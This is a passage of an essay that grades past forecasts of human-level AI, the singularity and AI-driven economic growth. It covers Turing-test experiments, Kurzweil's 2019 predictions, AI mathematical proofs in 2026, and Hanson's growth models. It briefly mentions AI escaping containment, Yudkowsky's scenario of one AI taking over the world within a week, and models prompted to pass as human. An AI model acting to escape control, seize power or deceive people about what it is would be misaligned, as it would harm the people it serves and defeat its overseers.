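| Androids make up 10% of the population | 2016 to 2020 | Missed | Not yet, and nowhere near |
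| Fully auto-piloted cars | 2016 to 2020 | On time, as taxis in one area | On time |
| AI gains a PhD | 2020s | Not yet due | Not yet |
| AI wins a Nobel Prize | 2020s | Not yet due | Not yet |

The entry on cars only just came true. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxis to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The entry was a miss if "fully auto-piloted cars" meant cars that ordinary people could buy. The supercomputer entry is the easiest to score. Frontier, an American machine, passed one exaflop, or a billion billion operations a second, in May 2022.

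Universities award degrees to people, so an AI could have the ability to earn a degree without receiving one, and the forecast has to be judged on both. A Japanese team came closest before the deadline. Its program outscored about four-fifths of the students who sat the same mock entrance exams, but in 2016 the team gave up hope of getting it into the University of Tokyo. In 2023, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4 to undergraduate psychology exams. The markers failed to detect 94% of them and on average gave them higher marks than the students' own work. These were take-home exams and made up only part of a degree, so it is generous to say that AI reached the forecast ability six years late.

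The best evidence of how much software AI writes is Google's statement in October 2026 that AI was writing most of its production code. Google is not a typical software company, and nobody has a reliable figure for software worldwide.

AI tutors look promising, but the evidence covers very little teaching. Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported in 2025 that students in a Harvard physics course learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a well-designed class, but the experiment covered only two lessons. To confirm the BT entry, researchers would have to compare AI with ordinary teachers over whole courses and in many subjects, including with pupils who don't want to be in class.

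The entry on machine knowledge is vague. If it compares a machine with one person, a search engine already met that standard in 2005. If it compares machines with everything humanity knows, the answer depends on whether a fact in a database counts as knowledge.

No parliament has an AI member. In the 2024 British general election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to let a chatbot and its users decide his policies, and won 179 votes. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. Unlike that title, a seat in parliament requires an election and usually a change in the law.

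The entry on androids was by far the least accurate. A tenth of Britain's population in 2020 was about 6.7 million people, while the world had only about three million industrial robots, nearly all of them mechanical arms.

The last two entries have until the end of 2029. The Nobel committees honoured AI research in 2024 but gave the prizes to people, including Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who won for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot, Xueba 01, to a four-year doctoral programme in drama. If the academy awards the degree on schedule, the PhD entry will succeed in 2029, whether or not the robot could have earned a doctorate elsewhere.

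### Can people tell a chatbot from a person?

The chatbot entry is the only one on the list that researchers have tested repeatedly. Their method comes from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which was which. For nearly seventy years no program came close to passing the test.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players recognised it 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so by 2023 language models were already hard to spot in a two-minute chat.

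Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then ran Turing's full version, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at once. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they recruited 126 students and 158 people online and gave each judge five minutes. They instructed some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it had this instruction, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%.

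If people couldn't tell the machine from the human, they would choose the machine half the time. A score of 73% means these judges could see a difference but usually mistook the machine for the human. LLaMa's 56% is closer to what Neild and Pearson meant by "indistinguishable".

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. GPT-4o, also without a persona, got 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Nobody thinks ELIZA is more intelligent than GPT-4o, so the test can't be measuring intelligence in any ordinary sense. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that the models succeeded by making the mistakes a person would make.

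In a repeat with 205 new participants and longer games of fifteen minutes each, judges still chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time.

A newer experiment casts doubt on Bergen's view that the models could act human but couldn't work out for themselves what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and had it write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. They predicted that the judges would beat chance, but of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

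With so few judges, the margin of error is wide enough that Finnish judges in general might be right almost two-thirds of the time. Half of the judges began by looking at the language, and many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Such judgements were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models.

Models do worse when the judges know more about the person or way of life in question. In Segersven's earlier test with rock climbers, a model got the slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions in which each participant was both player and judge. People still sometimes mistook models for humans, though human traits remained recognisable.

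Wellyanto and colleagues set a harder task, in which the machine had to imitate a particular person in front of people who knew them. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues preferred the system to a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. Either result could easily be luck. Even so, the experiment shows how far the question has moved since 2005, when it was still only a prediction that a machine could pass for any human at all.

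The experiments don't quite settle the BT entry, because they report how often judges were right on average, while the entry is about the share of the population that can't tell, which it puts at 95%. A judge who guesses correctly once may only be lucky. Researchers would need to test the same people many times and count those who consistently beat chance, and none of these studies did that. The verdict of fifteen years late is based on the GPT-4.5 games, which took place in 2025, and it covers only short conversations with a model instructed to pass as human.

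### Grading Kurzweil's 2019

In 2020, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised a grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. He split them into 105 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to take the statements in random order and to judge them against the world as it was in 2019. The second rule mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that many classes and meetings would be online, and the pandemic, which he had not predicted, had just moved them there.

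Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned their marks, and 24 of those graded all 105 statements. Nearly two-thirds of the marks went against Kurzweil, with half "false" and another 15% "weakly false". About a quarter favoured him, with 12% each for "true" and "weakly true". Graders couldn't decide on the remaining 10%.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 had done better, with roughly as many right as wrong in Armstrong's earlier exercise. The graders were still much harsher than Kurzweil. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, one set of graders called 30% of the 2009 predictions true and 57% false, while Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 as correct by one reckoning and 127 of 147 by another.

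The figure for 2019 should be read with care because the 105 statements weren't independent. The graders agreed unanimously on only five, all of which they judged false and all of which were about virtual reality or remote touch. Kurzweil expected people to spend much of their lives in convincing virtual environments, and each detail of that picture counted as a separate error. Easy statements raised the score. Armstrong had told the graders to ignore how trivial a statement was, and the best mark went to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. He defended that prediction, arguing that many people in 1999 expected something closer to utopia. The second-best mark went to a more impressive prediction, that people would try to protect their privacy with strong encryption while databases recorded nearly every move they made.

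The graders were also volunteers from LessWrong, a forum whose members think a lot about AI, and they often disagreed by a full point or more. Much of the list had nothing to do with AI. A score of 24% is therefore a poor guide to whether Kurzweil is right about human-level AI in 2029.

The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) is a harsher review, but it is more useful for the statements about AI because it gives reasons. The blogger believes that the brain can't account for the mind, so the verdicts need checking. But the post quotes the predictions with their page numbers and describes what the blogger saw in May 2019. Kurzweil had written that most learning would take place through intelligent software teachers. The blogger replied that nobody could download a "history teacher" app and talk to it as they would to a person. Kurzweil also expected the vast majority of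 transactions to include a simulated person, and the blogger found very few that did. Both verdicts look right for 2019.

Kurzweil predicted that people would be beginning to have relationships with automated personalities. The blogger wrote that this wasn't happening, but he was probably wrong. Xiaoice, a Chinese chatbot that Microsoft designed for emotional conversation, already had many millions of users, and Kurzweil had predicted only the beginning of such relationships.

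Some readers of Armstrong's results wondered whether Kurzweil had the right events and the wrong dates. His predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029 if he was ten years too early, or by 2039 if things take twice as long as he thought. Neither rule fits the evidence so far very well, because his predictions about conversation with machines have held up much better than those about bodies and senses. By 2026 anyone could talk about history with a chatbot, so the software teacher he predicted was only a few years late, although most learning still happens without one. People still don't make ordinary phone calls through three-dimensional displays in their glasses. Kurzweil also expected lifespans of over a hundred years by 2019, when the American figure was 78.9, and the gap has barely narrowed since.

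### From narrow programs to new mathematics

The best AI programs of 2019 each excelled at only one task. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by the end of the decade other programs had reached the top level in poker and in the video game *StarCraft II*. Phones could transcribe speech and translate menus. OpenAI's GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph but then became incoherent. None of these systems was yet "merely fantastically useful" by the standard Good set in 1962.

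Seven years later, language models write software, answer questions in most academic subjects and work for hours on a task without help. Their most surprising results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

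Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Written out for human readers it ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A proof in this form raises four questions, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier:

- Does the formal statement in the code say the same thing as the hypothesis?
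- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean itself?

Lean's developers and the community that maintains its mathematical library completed these checks within a day and announced their "full confidence" in the proof, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but understanding why will take them much longer.

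The proof was one of several major results that autumn. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases can break down. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes a 16-year-old who was settling conjectures with AI tools on her laptop.

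AI's results in physics have been less clear-cut. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity that he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still arguing about it. Lean can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises describe the universe. The physicist Nathaniel Craig used the same model on an old problem in simulating particle physics on a grid, and called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

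AI has advanced fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which excludes much of human work. Models still misread pictures and diagrams that most people find easy. They can also answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rephrases it. This inconsistency matters more in a job than in a proof, where one success out of many attempts is enough. Robots lag further behind. The BT timeline predicted that machines would clean, wash and fetch things in the home by 2017, but in 2026 most households with a robot have a robot vacuum.

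Human-level AI has therefore not arrived, and the forecasts by Pearson and Voss, for 2015 to 2020, were wrong by at least six years. The abilities of the 2026 models are uneven, far better than almost everyone's at proving theorems but worse than a child's at some visual puzzles. Nobody in the 1990s predicted when AI would have that mix of abilities.

### Has a singularity begun?

On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," according to a news story reposted on a discussion site (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*). He had used the same greeting for a claimed 25-fold improvement in the safety of Tesla's driving software. In August, IT之家's *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026) had reported that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the singularity had begun. Both men run companies that benefit if people believe this.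 Musk also uses the term very loosely, since a safer car is neither superhuman nor a sign of runaway progress.

Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, offers more of an argument. He lists events from six days of November, including the Riemann proof, the rival proofs about VP and VNP, the gravity paper, and a historian's use of GPT-6 Astra to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook. He writes that any one of these would have led the news a few years earlier. That is fair, but one crowded week is weak evidence of a lasting change of pace, especially when companies consider their rivals in choosing release dates.

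The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the Clay Millennium Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. He wrote in September that "the wild prophecies have come true", and he has no patience with people who now say that they meant some other test. He is right that moving the test each time makes a view impossible to refute. But his colleagues had named those events as warnings that superintelligence was coming, so the events could be genuine warnings even if superintelligence had not yet arrived.

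Yudkowsky treats the Riemann proof in the same way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which he compares it to a company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the process that made it may be able to go further. He fears that methods that work on anything testable will also work on making better AI. He once put 90% of the probability of a singularity between 2005 and 2020, so he has reason to be careful, and he does not say that it has begun.

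Others think the claim is premature. VentureBeat argues that people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and have to make sense of the results. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, so they don't think it is here yet. Legg, who in 2009 gave 2028 as his average date for human-level AI, brought his forecast forward on 25 November.

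In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, calls the result amazing but says that Claude could not have managed it alone. Alpöge guided it for months. Marcus argues that if human-level AI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

This is a good argument against the claim that human-level AI is here, though weaker than it was a few months earlier. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. Those problems were less famous, but no expert guided the model through them.

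Marcus's argument is even weaker against a singularity in Vinge's sense, because Vinge never required the superhuman intelligence to be a machine working alone. In 1993 he recommended, among other projects, combining human intuition with computer search on problems that people usually left to machines. Alpöge and Claude together did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years, and Vinge would have had little reason to disqualify them because one of the two was human.

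He might have disqualified them for being too narrow. He didn't count a person with a PhD and a good workstation as superhuman, however well that person would do on intelligence tests with the workstation's help. A mathematician who exchanges messages with a model for several months, but gets no better at running a company or raising a child, probably falls short too.

The case for a singularity is weakest on the other half of Vinge's definition, runaway progress. Vinge meant progress in general, and he expected the change to be faster than any technical revolution so far, with people in a "Post-Human era" perhaps a month or two after it began. Earlier expectations have failed in mathematics. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. But Google's measurements in October showed no significant speed-up even in its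 AI research. Outside the laboratories, buildings go up and medicines reach patients about as fast as they did in 2019.

One of Vinge's minor predictions does fit the present. He wrote that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event came closer, and that the event might still come as a surprise. In 1993 people discussed the singularity at a NASA symposium and on a few mailing lists, and by 2026 the heads of large companies were announcing it on social media. The idea could spread this way in the years before a singularity, but also during an ordinary boom.

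Under Vinge's criterion, a singularity had not begun by December 2026, although greater-than-human intelligence was closer than most people had expected a year earlier. His range ends in 2030, so his forecast has four years left.

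## Did the predicted wealth appear?

By the end of 2026, no economy had grown nearly as fast as forecasters of a singularity had described. World output grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 2010s and again in 2025 and 2026, while some forecasters had written of economies doubling every eighteen months, or even every two weeks. Most of them expected this only after machines could replace human workers, so slow growth before then doesn't prove them wrong. A few of their forecasts had dates, and those due by 2020 failed.

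### Kurzweil's growth rate that doubles

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil extended his theory of accelerating technology to the economy, arguing that the rates of technical progress and economic growth both double about every ten years. If so, an economy growing by 3.5% a year in 2001 would grow by 7% in 2011 and 14% in 2021. He thought economists missed this because a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they assumed the recent growth rate would continue.

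His main evidence was American labour productivity, the amount workers produce in a given time. It had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994, by 2.4% a year after that, and at an annual rate of 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. He believed the true figures were even higher, because official statisticians allowed too little for improvements in quality. He cited the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils, who estimated that existing goods had been getting better by 1.5% a year, while the official method, by his account, assumed 0.5%.

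Kurzweil opened the essay by promising readers $40 trillion. He argued that investors were pricing shares as if growth would stay constant, and that share prices "should triple" once investors understood that growth would accelerate. He valued the stock markets at about $20 trillion, so tripling would add $40 trillion. He expected investors to change their minds gradually over "the next several years", and wrote in a heading that the 1990s boom was not a bubble.

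He didn't show how he calculated the tripling, and it doesn't follow from his growth forecast. In the simplest textbook formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the dividend growth rate. If investors require 7%, raising expected dividend growth from 4% to 6% would triple the price. If growth kept doubling every decade, it would soon pass 7%, and the formula would give no finite price.

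Instead, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 40% between January 2001 and October 2002 and did not reach three times its starting level until 2021. By then, inflation and two decades of ordinary growth could account for much of the rise. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", but in 2009 the United States had its deepest recession since the 1930s.

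The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* points out that Kurzweil was reluctant to forecast national output in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). An economist writing for Econlib (2005) proposed testing his ideas by whether output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. If it was, growth would make worries about Medicare, Social Security and the external debt of the United States look trivial. A fivefold rise in twenty years requires growth of 8.4% a year. Kurzweil's 2001 rule implied that total American output would grow six- or sevenfold over those years, which would have passed the test. Output per person actually rose by about 30% between 2005 and 2025.

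The same economist wrote in TCS Daily (2005) that Kurzweil's argument might explain why shares have long earned more than bonds, by a wider margin than the extra risk seems to justify. If investors always underestimate growth, shares will keep doing better than they expect. This explanation requires growth to keep accelerating, which it did not do.

### Hanson's workers that can be copied

Robin Hanson's forecast depends on the difference between machines that help workers and machines that replace them. A better saw makes a carpenter more productive. A machine that can do everything the carpenter does competes with him, and a factory can build another one much faster than a family can raise a carpenter. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first circulated in 1998, put this difference into a standard model of economic growth. In its simplest version, the growth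 rate is:

(*a* + *αh* + *γc*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

Here *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* is the growth of the human workforce and *c* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The other letters measure how much each input contributes to output: *α* for labour, *β* for ordinary capital such as factories and roads, and *γ* for computers.

Hanson set *a* at 1% and *h* at 1.5%, and assumed that the price of computers halves every two years, which makes *c* about 35%. With *α* at 0.25, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines can do all the work people do, the 0.25 for labour is added to *γ*, which becomes 0.27, and the human term disappears. Growth is then (1% + 0.27 × 35%) / 0.23, or about 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

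Growth rises for two reasons. More than a quarter of the economy's inputs now get cheaper as fast as computers do. Investors can also now buy more workers, so each year's extra output pays for more of them the next year.

The doubling time depends heavily on the assumptions. It lengthens from 18 months to 27 if customers insist on human service for a fifth of what labour used to contribute, and falls below six months if the contributions of all the inputs are raised by a fifth. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, shifting less than a twentieth of labour's contribution to machines was enough to make growth accelerate without limit. He didn't rely on it, because he wanted estimates that nobody could attribute to an unusual model.

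In Hanson's model, people could become rich very quickly if they kept their share of the capital, including the machines, but anyone who had only their labour to sell could not count on sharing in the wealth.

The equation does not predict when any of this will happen. Hanson thought machines would take over jobs gradually as they got cheaper, with no particular date on which anyone "invents" machine intelligence. To show that such fast growth was not absurd, he cited his own projection from historical trends, which gave about 2025 as the median date for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years. He warned that the projection was highly uncertain.

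### Hunting, farming, industry and what comes next

That projection came from separate research that doesn't depend on AI. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of steady growth. The economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

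The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth is faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy will double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson called the agreement between these figures "remarkably precise", but it is based on only a few past changes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he later suggested that human-level machine intelligence could start the new mode.

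He was much less sure of the date, and gave several:

- His projection in the machine intelligence paper had a median of about 2025.
- In June 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told the Extropians list that the change might come within about fifty years and bring a doubling time of between one month and four years.
- In the same month he published *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), which starts from the supply of and demand for investment and puts fast growth about a century and a half away.
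- By May 2000 his preferred model gave dates between 2067 and 2120, along with two, 1976 and 1996, that had already passed.

Hanson also tested his models on past data. Using only data up to 1900, his preferred version would have predicted that world output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. The model got the speed of industrial growth almost exactly right but the timing wrong by decades. Hanson concluded that his predicted growth rates were more reliable than his predicted dates.

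One of Hanson's dates falls at the end of the 2010s. In his preferred model, the newer industrial economy has been gaining on the older one for centuries and overtakes it in 2020. An earlier draft gave 2019, which Hal Finney told Hanson in March 2000 he had at first taken for a typing error. The model did not forecast a singularity or AI for that date, but it did imply a growth rate that can be checked against the record. Growth at the moment of overtaking is halfway between the rates of the two economies, or about 5.5% a year, up from about 5% in 2000.

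### Twenty orders of magnitude in a week

The most extreme figure comes from a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. People sometimes cite it as Yudkowsky's forecast that economic output could rise by a factor of 10<sup>20</sup> in about a week. That would require 66 doublings, one every two and a half hours. At 3% annual growth, one doubling takes 23 years, and 66 would take more than 1,500 years.

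In the exchange that includes *Two Visions Of Heritage* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008), Hanson described Yudkowsky's view that one AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. Hanson, not Yudkowsky, guessed that this meant "over twenty orders of magnitude" of growth in the AI's capability. He later explained that by capability he meant the AI's total capacity to do things, "something like economic product".

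Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected that bringing an AI to a critical point would take some years, and that its capability would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it got nanotechnology and by more afterwards. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if the whole rise took two years. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes the figure as a forecast of economic output. It includes his reply in a footnote and argues that the prediction would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude. That argument is fair, but a reader who sees only the main text will think he was more definite than he was.

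If twenty orders of magnitude took two years, capability would double every eleven days, which is within the range Hanson had suggested for the next growth mode. So Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about where growth would happen than about how fast it could become. Hanson expected a whole economy of machines to speed up together, because innovations spread and no project can do everything itself. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull far ahead of the rest.

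If Hanson is right, growth should pick up across the economy as machines take over more jobs. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI has very little effect on the world until a small team succeeds, so decades of ordinary growth are not evidence against it. Yudkowsky gave no date for the jump in this exchange.

### Which forecasts had come due?

The table converts the forecasts to a common scale. Only the first four had a date that has passed.

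| Forecast | Made in | When | Growth it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: the growth rate doubles every decade | 2001 | Continuously | 9% to 12% a year in 2015–2019, about 20% in 2026 |
| Hanson: the industrial economy overtakes the older one | 2000 | 2020 | About 5.5% a year |
| Econlib's test of Kurzweil | 2005 | 2025 | 8.4% a year per person |
| Hanson: the economy starts doubling every one to two years | 1998 | Median about 2025 | 41% to 100% a year |
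| Hanson: machines can replace most labour | 1998 | When machines are cheap enough | 45% a year |
| Hanson: the next growth mode | 2000 | Perhaps within a century | Doubling about every two weeks |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky: one AI's capability | 2008 | After AI can improve itself | Up to 10<sup>20</sup>-fold, at a disputed speed |

Of these forecasts, only Kurzweil's rule predicted exceptional growth throughout the late 2010s. The median of 2025 is a weaker prediction than it looks, since it means the forecaster considered a later date as likely as an earlier one.

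### How fast did economies grow?

Growth in the late 2010s was ordinary. UNCTAD's *Trade and Development Report 2019* (2019) gives world economic growth as 2.8%, 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.0% for 2015 to 2018, with a forecast of 2.3% for 2019. The American figures were 2.9%, 1.6%, 2.2% and 2.9%, with a forecast of 2.2%. American growth had averaged 3.6% in the 1990s, when Kurzweil thought he saw the start of an explosion. His rule predicted that the growth rate would rise, but it fell. World growth was about half the 5.5% that Hanson's model implies for 2020.

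Productivity growth did not accelerate either. If the annual rate of 2.4% that Kurzweil cited had doubled every decade, it would have been above 8% by 2019. The rate averaged 1.5% from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019.

The figures for 2025 and 2026 are a little better but still within the usual range. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025 and will grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. It expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. The IMF's world figures tend to be higher than UNCTAD's because it gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. A war in the Middle East raised oil prices in 2026, but the IMF's view is that spending on AI made up for the damage, according to Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and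 debt threaten outlook*.

American output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. That is how much it would rise in a year if the quarter's gain continued. The first estimate for the quarter was 3.6%. Kurzweil's 5.3% also came from a single quarter, and the years after it show that one quarter's rate is of little use in forecasting.

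Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than in the previous twelve years but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947. Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the 2007–2019 rate. AI may have contributed to this, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out.

### How much of this growth was AI?

So far AI has added to growth mainly because companies are spending on it. Building a data centre counts as output in the year it is built, even if it never proves useful. In 2025 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft together invested about $400 billion, much of it in data centres and chips. That was equal to more than 1% of US output.

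The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. He cautioned that the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other businesses would have invested more. The figure also does not subtract imports. When an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, the purchase adds to American investment, but the chip is part of Taiwan's output. The United States and China together accounted for more than three-quarters of net imports of AI computing hardware in 2025.

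Kurzweil and Hanson predicted wealth from what the machines produce, and there is much less evidence of that. The IMF found that AI can make particular tasks much more efficient but that its effect on whole economies is still limited, according to 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). In an IMF scenario where investment in AI pays off unusually well, world output in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in the IMF's main forecast. The world economy adds that much in about ten weeks at its 2026 growth rate, and would add it in about five days at Hanson's 45% a year.

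The boom is also pushing prices up for now, because data centres need land, electricity, building workers and equipment. Kurzweil expected technology to hold inflation down, and cheaper production might do so in the long run. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7% in 2026, though it attributes most of the rise to energy and food.

### Wealth on paper, and who holds it

Company valuations come closest to the predicted wealth. In October 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion, and OpenAI employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. These valuations reflect investors' estimates of future profits. Nvidia's sales in its last full financial year had been about $130 billion, so its valuation equaled nearly forty years of sales at that level.

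A rise in share prices does not produce goods or services. If Kurzweil had persuaded every investor in 2001 and share prices had tripled overnight, the world would have had no more food, houses or medicine the next morning. Shareholders could have bought a larger share of what already existed, but not all at once, because prices would have fallen if everyone had tried to sell. An official at the IMF named an AI-related fall in share prices as one of the main risks to the financial system in 2026. If profits are lower than investors expect, much of this wealth could disappear even if all the data centres keep running.

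The richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, and the poorer half hold about 1%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, owned about 3.5% of the company in October 2025, worth roughly $175 billion. Ordinary investors could not buy shares in OpenAI. After it reorganised that month, its charitable foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

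Income has also shifted from pay to profits. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Companies outside finance made 18.7% more profit on each unit of output than a year earlier. Over the same year, hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) also covers this gap. Workers' share had been falling since about 2000, though, so AI can't be the main cause of the long decline.

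The gains are uneven between countries too. The IMF found that 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth in October 2026, compared with 54 in April. Energy importers with little part in the technology industry paid more for oil and got little from the boom. Some benefits spread more widely than the money. A student in a poor country can learn algebra from a free chatbot, for example, though this hardly shows up in any measure of output or wealth.

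### Why hasn't strong AI brought fast growth?

In Hanson's own model, computers have little effect on growth while they do only a few jobs, and growth takes off once machines do most jobs. In 2026 they were nowhere near doing most jobs, so the model predicts modest growth for now. But everyone else predicts that too, so modest growth gives the model little support.

A deeper objection is that machines can't do every task. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. American farming, the classic example, became far more productive over the twentieth century, but people could eat only so much, so food got cheap and farming shrank to about 1% of the economy. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free, people will spend a larger part of their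 income on housing, care and whatever else is still expensive, and growth will depend on how quickly those industries improve.

Hanson's equation rules this out because it holds each input's share of the economy fixed, however cheap computers become. If computers' share shrinks as they get cheaper, the 45% figure is too high. The objection is much weaker if machines can do every task, including building houses and looking after the sick, because no human bottleneck would be left. That would take capable robots as well as clever software.

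Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7% in total over ten years. He assumed that businesses would find it profitable to hand about 5% of the economy's tasks to AI in that time, and that this would make those tasks about 14% cheaper, then multiplied the two figures. The method is sound for a technology that makes existing tasks cheaper, but the result is only as reliable as the 5% estimate, which he based on what AI could do in the early 2020s. Models have improved a great deal since. The calculation also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

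Another common explanation is that the gains are delayed. Power stations were selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get most of their power from electric motors until about 1920. Owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The big improvement came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Companies may need a similar reorganisation to get much out of AI. This is plausible, but people could say the same about any technology that disappoints, so the explanation needs a date by which the gains should appear.

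Statisticians surely miss some of the benefit of new technology, such as the value of free services. Believers can also cite Kurzweil's argument about quality to suggest that statisticians may miss much of it, but his own estimate of the error was about one percentage point a year. Adding that to American growth in 2026 gives 3.3%, while his rule requires about 20%.

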